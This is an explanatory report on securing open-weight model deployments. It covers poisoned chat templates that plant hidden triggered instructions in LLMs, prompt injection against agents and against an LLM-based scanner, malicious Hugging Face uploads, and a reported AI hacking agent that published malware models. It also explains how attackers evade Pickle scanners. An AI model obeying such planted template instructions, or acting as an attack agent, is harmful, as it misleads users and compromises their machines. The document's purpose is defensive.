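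The template usually runs on the model server after the gateway has passed on the messages, so the retailer's input filter would not inspect the added instruction and its gateway log would not record it. In prompt injection through a retrieved document, by contrast, the attacker's text arrives as data that a filter can inspect.

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the poisoned template, and with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per combination. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template and the trigger were both present, and barely changed otherwise. The Qwen models were least affected, but their accuracy still fell from 91% to 25%. The errors were believable.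 For example, one model had correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest, but under the attack its answer changed to a doctor.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was present, they included it in 90% of answers if told to make it visible, 81% if told to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% if told to encode it. No model included the address without the trigger. An obvious attack on the retailer would be a template that directs customers to a fake payment page when they use the word "refund".

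The study covered 18 models but compared the four inference engines (the programs that load and run models) on only three of them. For those three, results on the other engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. Testing three models is probably enough, because all four engines run the same template and give the model the same text, so the choice of engine should make little difference.

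On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the poisoned template made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 69% of runs with one model, 61% with another and 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's lower rate isn't evidence of caution, because in most runs where the attack failed, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning.

Defences against prompt injection performed poorly in tests. One that marks off outside data had no measurable effect on the AgentDojo benchmark. On a second benchmark, a different defence cut attackers' success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

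Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and none of its automatic scans flagged them. They recommend comparing a file's template with the one the original publisher released, but doubt that this would work across a whole hub, since many people change templates for good reasons. The comparison is easier for a single deployer, which runs a handful of models and knows its own changes. A deployer can also keep a reviewed copy of the template and configure the engine to use that instead of the one in the file.

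The retailer would need to compare Deskhand's template with both the start-up's original and Alibaba's template for the base model. The original would show whether somebody had altered a copy, but not whether the start-up itself had added the hidden text. Alibaba's template could reveal that.

Compressed GGUF files make this check more important, because the original developers often release only full-size weights and volunteers make the compressed versions that people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. Most files therefore share a template with other files, so a template that matches no other deserves a closer look.

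Someone can also use a template to attack the machine if the server runs the template without restrictions. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models. The library's developers fixed it by limiting what templates could do, but templates can still add text because that is their normal function.

### Attacks found on Hugging Face in November 2026

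On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 had GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Düzgün, who published the results, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

One account, Mir2k, combined unread bytes with a poisoned template. It uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the models' original, clean templates with ones that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into a Windows terminal would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the files alone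 triggers nothing.

A reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have approved both models, but the unread bytes had been there since the day of upload. A deployer that keeps its own copy wouldn't have received the new templates unless it downloaded the models again.

The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template in each of the account's three models inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This only works on an agent with permission to run commands. The retailer's assistant doesn't have that permission, but the coding tools its engineers use might.

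The five models together had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün describes these as "2400+ Victims" in the title but notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a file twice, automated tools download files, and many people who download a model never run it. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has a version whose template doesn't print the command. The number of people who ran the program is unknown and could be very small.

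Five in 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. That is somewhat reassuring, but the scan could find only the patterns it looked for, and Fogel and colleagues describe ways to disguise a template from pattern matching. The figure is therefore best read as a minimum for one day.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick matched the copy's hash to the malicious file. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so a deployer has to search its own storage.

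Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog found a different campaign, which it attributes with high confidence to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a fake Llama model designed to attack through three of the routes at once. Its configuration named custom Python files, two Pickle files contained the same malicious code, and its chat template was written to escape the restrictions on templates. The code collected passwords, keys and access tokens from the machine that loaded the model.

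Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the model's code published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained only custom code and no weights. Hugging Face's scans raised no warning, which makes sense if they mainly examine Pickle, since there was none to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the agent. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

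Default settings would have blocked all three routes for most users. PyTorch, the library that reads most Pickle model files, has blocked this kind of code by default since version 2.6. The transformers library restricts what templates can do, and it ran the custom code only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The most exposed deployers had turned that setting on to get an earlier model working and never turned it off.

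The stolen data went back to Hugging Face as new files in one of the attacker's repositories. On a network that allows traffic to Hugging Face, this could easily look like normal use. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. The retailer can block both for its model servers, because they get their files from its own registry.

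## How model scanners work and how often they are wrong

A model scanner's false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful files it misses. A scan can also fail to finish, which leaves the deployer without a verdict.

Most published tests of scanners use Pickle files, because loading one can run an attacker's code. If Deskhand arrives as Safetensors weights, a Pickle scanner has nothing to read, and its clean report doesn't show whether the chat template or the configuration is safe. Safer weights can still come with Pickle files. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found retrained versions of well-known LLMs that included an extra Pickle file recording the training settings. A server doesn't need that file to run the model, so the retailer can delete it.

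### Checking imports against a list

A Pickle file normally has to import a function before calling it. The simplest scanners therefore read the file's instructions without running them, pick out the imports and compare them with a list.

ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, so a file passes unless it imports something known to be dangerous. The list can never be complete, because many Python libraries contain a harmless-looking function that can run commands. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious models (10.7%). Five used functions that weren't on the list, and three fetched additional harmful content while loading. The ninth hid its payload after a stop instruction, where ModelScan ended its analysis.

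Fickling uses an allowlist and flags any import that isn't on it. This catches dangerous functions that nobody has thought to ban, but it also flags harmless models that use an unusual library. Trail of Bits built an allowlist for machine learning from 3,000 Pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, according to its article *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the safe ones.

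Qin and colleagues, whose Pickle survey is discussed in the previous section, found that Fickling wrongly flagged 99.6% of harmless models. They blame its default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in Python items and so excludes most of what machine-learning libraries need. The two tests probably used different settings of the same tool. A deployer should turn on the machine-learning allowlist and test Fickling on a few models it already trusts.

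PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list. It treats some imports as safe and others as dangerous, and reports the rest as suspicious. Of 8,859 recent Pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, Qin and colleagues counted 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

Most of those 21 were image-recognition models that import getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An image library uses getattr to rebuild a layer, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. A scanner that checks only the imported name can't distinguish these uses.

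### Running the file or counting its instructions

Another approach is to load the model and watch what happens. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) introduced a detector of this kind, which later papers call ModelTracer. It records the loading program's requests to the operating system, such as requests to start another program or open a network connection. Disguising the code in the file doesn't help an attacker much if the code still has to make those requests.

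ModelTracer has to run on an isolated machine because it runs any malware in the model file. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it flagged none of the 252 harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones (47.6%). Its list of suspicious requests doesn't include reading or writing files, so it can miss an attack that only copies or alters data.

ModelTracer also records only what the code does during a single run. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested a payload that checks for a virtual machine before acting, and ModelTracer missed it in two of the three forms of attack. This is a problem because a virtual machine is an obvious place to run ModelTracer.

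Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, trained classifiers on the mix of instructions in a file. For each kind of Pickle instruction, they calculated

frequency = instructions of that kind ÷ all instructions in the file

The classifier receives only these frequencies, not the names of the functions the file imports or the arguments it passes to them, so avoiding well-known function names doesn't fool it. Padding a malicious file with harmless instructions might fool it, but the researchers leave tests of such manipulation to future work.

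Their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion of their own 727-file collection and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. On a collection from Kellas and colleagues that it hadn't trained on, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained to recognise harmless files in one collection may not recognise them in another.

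Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless report that their classifier beat PickleBall, a protective loader, on that second collection, with an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 81.22% against 76.09%. This contradicts their own table, in which PickleBall catches more of the malicious files (100%) and clears more of the harmless ones (79.8% against 60.8%), so it should have the higher F1 score on the same files.

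### DITTO: emulation and an LLM's judgement

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to work out what a file does with its imports without letting it do anything harmful. It has four steps:

1. The normal machine-learning library opens the model file and finds the Pickle data, so DITTO doesn't need its own rules for unpacking archives.
2. DITTO intercepts the data and emulates the loading process. It carries out routine instructions, but replaces risky imports, calls and changes with placeholders that record what would have happened.
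3. It works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that led to it. This cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. An LLM reads what remains and judges whether it looks like ordinary model loading.

One malicious model from Hugging Face produced 258 steps, and DITTO kept two of them. The first imported a function that runs text as code, and the second called that function on text from the file. The LLM classified the model as likely malicious. It judged an image-recognition model that used getattr to be safe, because the record showed that getattr was only fetching a normal part of a layer.

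Before testing DITTO, Qin and colleagues ran three existing scanners on 706 harmless models and nine attack files. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 models it managed to scan (25.4%). Based on the paper's breakdown, the 177 appear to include two attack files, but excluding them lowers the rate only to 25.2%. ModelScan's false-positive rate was 4.2%, but it completed only 69.8% of its scans and missed both attack files it scanned.

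These harmless models were an atypical sample. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had wrongly marked the other 21 "unsafe". The figures are good evidence that the scanners perform poorly on difficult files, but PickleScan's false-positive rate on ordinary downloads could be quite different.

With models added from Kellas and colleagues, the main benchmark contained 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. DITTO completed every scan and caught all 92 malicious models in each of three runs. It wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run, or 0.7%.

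This is much better than the older scanners, but 92 attacks are too few to show that DITTO misses almost nothing. A scanner that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92 in a random sample. These attacks also weren't a random sample, since nine were examples the researchers had built to demonstrate the weaknesses DITTO addresses.

DITTO's results also depend heavily on the LLM it uses. The figures above are for the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. Those 24 were demonstrations that did things like print a message, so the LLM had some reason to call them harmless. A deployer would still want to know that a model file was running commands. Deployers should repeat their tests whenever they change the LLM, as they would for a new scanner.

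Qin and colleagues inspected all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In 13, the record lacked enough context to show that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the LLM gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning. For example, it found no malicious behaviour and then called the model likely malicious.

Using an LLM also makes prompt injection possible, because the record contains text that the attacker wrote. In one reported test, a malicious file contained an instruction telling the LLM to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still detected the file. This is mildly encouraging, but a real attacker could try many wordings.

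### Why studies of the same scanner disagree

Two of these studies use unrelated benchmarks that are both named PickleBench. Qin and colleagues' benchmark contains the 959 harmless and 92 malicious models described above. Pradhan and colleagues made theirs by inserting three kinds of attack into 1,000 harmless models, which gave 3,000 malicious ones. They measured false positives on a separate set of 3,000 harmless models.

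Each cell below gives the false-positive rate and then the false-negative rate.

| Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues, own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| PickleScan | not tested | 28.7% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 2.5% |
| Fickling | not tested | 99.5% / 1.2% | 94.5% / 0% | 14.3% / 42.9% |
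| ModelTracer | 0% / 47.6% | not tested | 0% / 10.6% | not tested |

The choice of harmless models explains part of the disagreement. Pradhan and colleagues took theirs only from models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Hugging Face runs versions of both PickleScan and ModelScan, so the 0% false-positive rates for these two scanners were close to guaranteed.

The choice of attacks matters just as much. Pradhan and colleagues designed theirs to avoid the functions on denylists, and the two scanners that rely on denylists caught none of the 3,000 attacks.

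Researchers also differ in how they run a scanner and read its output. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless model in the collection from Kellas and colleagues, while Kellas and colleagues report that it flagged 6.3% of a nearly identical set. The results may differ because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue in ModelScan's report as a detection. PickleScan's results similarly depend on whether researchers count "suspicious" as an alert.

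A deployer therefore can't take an error rate from a paper and expect to get the same rate. The retailer could get a rough false-positive rate by running its chosen scanner, with the settings it plans to use, on a few dozen harmless models of the kind it deploys. The false-negative rate is harder to measure, because the retailer can test only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

### How attackers get past scanners

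In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for weaknesses in four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's hosted version of PickleScan, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI. They found three classes of weakness.

- Some scanners don't open every kind of file that the loading library opens. The researchers found 22 ways to package Pickle data, and all four scanners missed 19 of them, even with an obvious payload inside.
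- A malformed file can crash the scanner and still load normally. Of nine such faults, seven worked against all four scanners.
- Denylists omit many dangerous functions. The researchers found 133 usable ones, and 89% of them got past the best scanner. Almost all got past the other three.

The deployer can limit the first two by rejecting any file that the scanner doesn't finish scanning. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, three scanners failed to scan any of the seven examples of unusual packaging. A pipeline that blocks files only after an explicit alert would have let all seven through.

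The third weakness is harder to fix. After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, Protect AI updated its scanner. But when Pradhan and colleagues later tried 57 of the function-based attacks, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. Fickling caught all 57, as expected, because it uses an allowlist.

ShadowPickle, which Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026, includes an attack on allowlists themselves. Its three attacks work as follows:

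- The model calls a function from an obscure public Python package.
- The model calls a function from a Python file that comes with it.
- The attacker replaces an approved Python module on the victim's machine with an altered copy. The model then imports only an approved name.

Allowlists stopped the first two attacks. PyTorch's weights-only mode, which refuses unlisted imports, blocked all 2,000 models that used them. It blocked only 39 of the 1,000 models that used the third attack, because of an unrelated detail in how the researchers had inserted the payload. When they changed that detail, it blocked none. All five scanners on Hugging Face also missed the third attack.

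Fickling flagged all 1,000, but only because it flagged almost everything. When Pradhan and colleagues added PyTorch's approved imports to Fickling's allowlist, it flagged none of the 1,000.

The third attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package. This can happen when a model's page lists packages for users to install. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. But anyone who installs and uses an attacker's package has already let the attacker's code onto the machine, with or without a model. The retailer should load models only on machines built from its own list of approved packages, and should never install a package just because it is listed on a model's page.

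Pradhan and colleagues also wrote a check for standard Python modules that come from the wrong folder. Weights-only mode with this check blocked all 1,000 models and raised no additional false alarms. They tested the check only against their own attack, so a variation might get around it.

Qin and colleagues did not test DITTO against ShadowPickle, so its 0% false-negative rate doesn't cover those attacks. DITTO should send the first two attacks to its LLM, because they import unapproved functions. It would probably miss the third, in which Pradhan and colleagues replaced a module on DITTO's approved list. DITTO's design relies on the machine being clean before loading starts, and it discards steps that involve only approved imports, so the LLM might never receive the relevant step.

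### Loaders that refuse unlisted functions

Restricted loaders apply an allowlist while a Pickle file loads. The best-known example is PyTorch's weights-only mode, which is its default setting. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, this mode stopped all 84 malicious models from running their code.

Weights-only mode blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in Pickle format and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only mode would block. In their test of 252 harmless models, it blocked 95 (37.7%), including all of the many image-recognition models from the YOLO family.

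Weights-only mode causes less trouble with LLMs. In Pradhan and colleagues' test of text-generation models, it blocked only 54 of the 3,000 harmless ones (1.8%). The true figure may be somewhat higher because they excluded models that Hugging Face's scanners flagged, but 1.8% is a better guide for the retailer than 37.7%.

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues developed, makes a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find out which classes and functions its models should need. It raises an error only if a model uses a forbidden item, since some models import things that they never use.

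In the same test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20.2%). It loaded only 15 of the 51 models from one version of YOLO, partly because those models used inconsistent names for the same code.

PickleBall relies on the library being trustworthy. Ohayon and colleagues point out that if an attacker has tampered with the library, the attacker's function could end up on the allowlist. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack on either loader.

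The more common danger is that someone turns the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables weights-only mode so that its models will load. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does the same. An engineer who never changes PyTorch's safe default can therefore still load models without its protection. The retailer can test for this by making a harmless Pickle file with an unlisted import and checking that its own loading program rejects the file.

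### What false alarms cost

Malicious files are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and its scanner catches all 10. The number of false alerts is

false alerts = harmless files × false-positive rate

With PickleScan's rate of 25.4%, this is 9,990 × 0.254, or about 2,537. With DITTO's 0.7%, it is about 70.

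| False-positive rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | 2,537 | 10 | 1 in 255 |
| 0.7% | 70 | 10 | 1 in 8 |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, PickleScan creates more than 420 hours of work and DITTO about 13. The two false-positive rates behind these figures come from different sets of models, but using the same set would widen the gap. On the benchmark where DITTO's rate was 0.7%, PickleScan's was 28.7%.

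False alarms may also make reviewers less careful. Liu and colleagues warn that people who see many of them will eventually stop reading the alerts. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 alerts in a row could easily dismiss the real one, in which case the scanner's perfect detection rate hasn't helped.

The rate of one malicious file in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could be much lower. If only one of the 10,000 files were malicious, DITTO would still produce about 70 false alerts, and only 1 alert in 71 would be real.

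False alerts are mostly a problem for model hubs and large companies. Missed attacks are a bigger concern for the retailer. If the retailer scans 40 Pickle files a year, a 25.4% false alert rate means about ten false alerts, which one engineer can review properly. At 0.7%, the retailer would get a false alert about once every three or four years.

### Refusing Pickle or converting it

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by refusing Pickle files. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding Pickle where possible, even though it makes a Pickle scanner. Safetensors, an alternative format, has been through independent security audits, according to Kellas and colleagues. The retailer can reject every Pickle file without having to judge which imports are dangerous, but it has to identify the files by their contents, not their extensions.

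A ban excludes some useful models, which is a serious drawback for a company that relies on specialised image or audio models. It matters less for the retailer, because the developers of major LLMs generally publish their weights in safer formats.

If the retailer really needs a model that exists only as Pickle, it can convert the file once and then discard the original:

1. Put the file on a disposable machine that has no network connection, passwords or customer data.
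2. Scan the file, then load it in weights-only mode.
3. Save the table of weights as Safetensors, and run a set of test prompts on both versions to check that they give matching results.
4. Copy out only the new file, then wipe the machine.
5. Check the new file on a clean machine before adding it to the registry.

If the Pickle file contains malicious code that gets past weights-only mode, the code has little to steal and no way to send it anywhere. It could still tamper with the new file, so the last check has to happen elsewhere. The retailer shouldn't turn off weights-only mode just because the machine is isolated. If the mode blocks the file, an engineer should find out which import triggered the block and why the model needs that import.

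Converting a Pickle file to Safetensors works well when the file contains only a table of weights and the loading library already has the code for the model's architecture, which is usually the case for LLMs. It works poorly when the file contains other Python objects, because Safetensors can't store them. Somebody then has to rebuild those parts from source code, and choosing another model may be less work.

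Converting the file copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them remains. The converted file won't match the developer's published hash, so the retailer should record the hashes of both versions and who made the conversion. It should also delete the Pickle original from any folder that a server can read. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the old file after converting a model, and a program with the wrong settings could still load it.

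## Verifying where a model file came from

A clean scan doesn't show that a file is the one its publisher released. Anywhere between the start-up and the retailer's server, someone could swap Deskhand's weights for ones retrained to give customers wrong advice, and a scanner for malicious code would not detect the swap.

### Hashes and signed lists

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the retailer has the right hash, it can check a copy of the file from any source.

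The hard part is getting the right hash. If the start-up publishes the hash on the same Hugging Face page as the file, anyone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature helps because the start-up signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret and off the page. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A model consists of several files, and signing only the weights leaves the others open to attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing only the weights as common practice, and notes that people often change templates and metadata files after signing. The paper's attack relies on those files being unsigned, and would fail if the deployer verified a signature covering all the model's files.

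CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed manifest, a single list of all the model's files and their hashes. A computer can hash the files in parallel, and a deployer that downloads only the Safetensors weights can check those without fetching the Pickle version. The deployer should also reject any file that isn't on the list. Otherwise an attacker could add a Python file to the folder, and every listed hash would still match.

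### The signer's identity

A valid signature shows only that somebody with a particular private key signed the list. The retailer still has to know whose key it was. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, supports several ways to establish this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

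With a plain key, the start-up gives customers its public key. This is simple and works offline, but each customer needs a safe way to get the key. With a certificate, an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation, so the retailer can trust one authority instead of collecting a key from every publisher. In both cases, anyone who steals the private key can sign models as the start-up until customers stop trusting that key.

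Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the following process for models:

1. The signing program proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, using a login token for a developer's account or an automated training job.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties the signing key to that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
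3. The program signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
4. The publisher uploads the certificate with the model, along with proof that the log contains the entry.

The log lets people check the signature after the certificate has expired. It also lets the start-up find unauthorised signatures made in its name, for example by a rogue employee, but only if somebody at the start-up watches the log.

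The log doesn't record which registry a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap, since the same signed file has identical signatures when uploaded to two registries. This is mostly an advantage for the retailer, which can check Deskhand the same way whether the copy comes from Hugging Face or a mirror.

Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate, including an attacker with a free email account. The retailer must therefore check that the certificate shows the start-up's exact identity and login provider, and never accept a model just because it has a valid signature. It should get that identity from the start-up's own website or a contract, because an impostor's Hugging Face page would list the impostor's identity.

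### Signing and checking a model with OMS

To sign Deskhand, the start-up runs a command-line tool on the model's folder. The tool works in four steps:

1. It hashes each file. For extremely large files, it can hash portions separately.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a plain key, a certificate's key or Sigstore.
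4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever is needed to check them in a small separate file.

Because the signature is in its own file, OMS works with any model format and doesn't change the model.

To verify the model, the retailer first decides which signer it will accept. The tool checks the signer and the signature, hashes the files on disk again, and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails. CoSAI suggests applying the deployer's other rules at this point, such as a ban on Pickle.

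CoSAI wants publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It recommends a second signature at publication. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, when a deployer selects it, and when someone uses it to build another model.

### Statements about how a model was made

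A signed manifest identifies the files but doesn't explain how anyone produced them. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, which for Deskhand could be:

- Integrity: the start-up states that these are the files it released.
- Provenance: the start-up's training system states that it made them from a particular Qwen revision, with particular data and settings.
- Property: a testing company states that the model achieved a certain score on a named test.

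CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. An organisation starts by signing individual models, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from. At the highest level, it publishes detailed signed statements that deployers can check automatically against their own rules. So far, OMS mainly supports the lowest level. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described support for extra fields, such as training data, as future work.

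SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording and grading how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA statement records who or what built the software, the instructions, parameters and environment variables used, and the hashes of the dependencies. For a model, the dependencies would include the base model and the datasets.

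*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes SLSA's original four levels, which run from a basic record of the build to a sealed build process with two-person review. Since version 1.0 in 2023, the highest build level has been 3. Level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and level 3 requires protection against forgery by the people running the build.

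These levels measure how hard it is to falsify the record, so a model trained on terrible data could still reach level 3. An outsider can check a software build by repeating it, but few deployers could afford to repeat a training run, and the result probably wouldn't match bit for bit. The retailer therefore mostly has to trust what the start-up says about how the model was trained. CoSAI says a deployer should trust a signer less after catching it in a false claim, which is sensible but doesn't protect the first deployer the signer deceives.

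Provenance is still useful after an incident. If Alibaba announced that one revision of Qwen was faulty, the retailer could look up whether Deskhand came from it.

The signature alone isn't enough, as the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds shows. The intruders put their code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself. Keeping the signing key safer would not have helped, although CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys.

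### Deskhand from download to load

The retailer starts by choosing a fixed revision. Hugging Face gives every change to a repository an identifier, and Unit 42 recommends passing it to the loading library with the model's name. Without it, the library fetches the latest version. A branch name such as "main" or a version tag doesn't fix the revision, because the owner can point either to a different one. Düzgün found a chat template that had turned malicious days after the upload, and a pinned revision would have kept it out.

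The download machine then verifies the start-up's signature. If the model also passes the scans and tests, the retailer signs the manifest with its own key and copies everything into the registry. Each server checks the retailer's signature when it loads the model and compares the hashes with those in the approval record.

The start-up's signature isn't enough for this last check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model from the same signer. Its signature would still be valid, even if the start-up had withdrawn the model because of a serious fault. CoSAI is right that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but the hub could still serve an old version.

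Using its own key also helps the retailer because its servers have no internet access. According to Kliukovkin, checking a Sigstore identity requires a connection to Sigstore's public services.

| Attack | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file on the hub or during download | Signature check after download | The signature covers only some of the files |
| The account's owner changes the files after approval | Pinned revision | The approved revision was already harmful |
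| An impostor copies a publisher's page | Check against the publisher's known identity | The real publisher doesn't sign its models |
| Someone registers a deleted account's name | Pinned revision and signature check | An engineer removes the pin when the download fails |
| An attacker substitutes an older signed model | Comparison with the approved hashes | The approval record is out of date |
| Someone alters a file in the registry | Check at load | The attacker can also change the approval record |

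The reused account name is easy to miss. If an owner deletes an account, downloads fail, so someone has a reason to investigate. But if the owner first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's files without any interruption.

Unit 42 demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. It also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to reusable names. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared. The retailer should search its own code for model names, including default settings and examples that engineers might copy.

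The server must not load a model if its signature is missing or the checking program crashes. An attacker who can replace the model can also delete the signature beside it. Kliukovkin's design blocks the model after any such error, but has a warning-only mode for use during a short migration. However, blocking lets an attacker with access to the registry stop the fallback from starting, so the retailer should test loading the fallback before it is needed in an outage.

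The checks take little time if the retailer hashes the file while downloading it. Kliukovkin found that doing this for a 140 GB model added less than 0.1% to the time, because the computer was mostly waiting for data. Hashing it afterwards meant reading the whole file again, which increased the time from 37 minutes to 57. For a 14 GB model, which is larger than a compressed Deskhand, the extra pass took about 13 seconds.

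The retailer could also store its models in the format used for software containers, as proposed in the ModelPack specification from CNCF (2025), a cloud software foundation. Servers can then request a model by its hash instead of its name. This can also be faster. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 12 seconds on a machine that already had it, compared with 41 minutes to download it again from ordinary storage. Kliukovkin wrote the software for the faster method, but has published the data and test programs.

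### Impostors on Hugging Face

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported fake models on Hugging Face. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers.

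The most popular of these repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user had turned on trust_remote_code, its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's third-party scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary-looking Python.

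That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer machines were mining for long. After complaints, Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared several days later.

A model's popularity is poor evidence that it is genuine. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The copy had a nearly identical model page and contained a program that stole information from Windows computers. In May, it was among the site's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads.

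Pinning a revision wouldn't have helped with either campaign, since the user would have pinned the malicious one. Checking the signature against an identity the user already associated with Alibaba or OpenAI would have exposed the fakes, if the user treated a missing signature as a failure. But a deployer can apply that rule only to publishers that sign their models. For other publishers, the deployer has to follow a link from the publisher's own website and compare the account name letter by letter.

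A signature also can't make an unknown publisher trustworthy. The owner of MENXIANGYU could have signed the miner under a real identity, and the signature would have verified.

### How many models carry signatures

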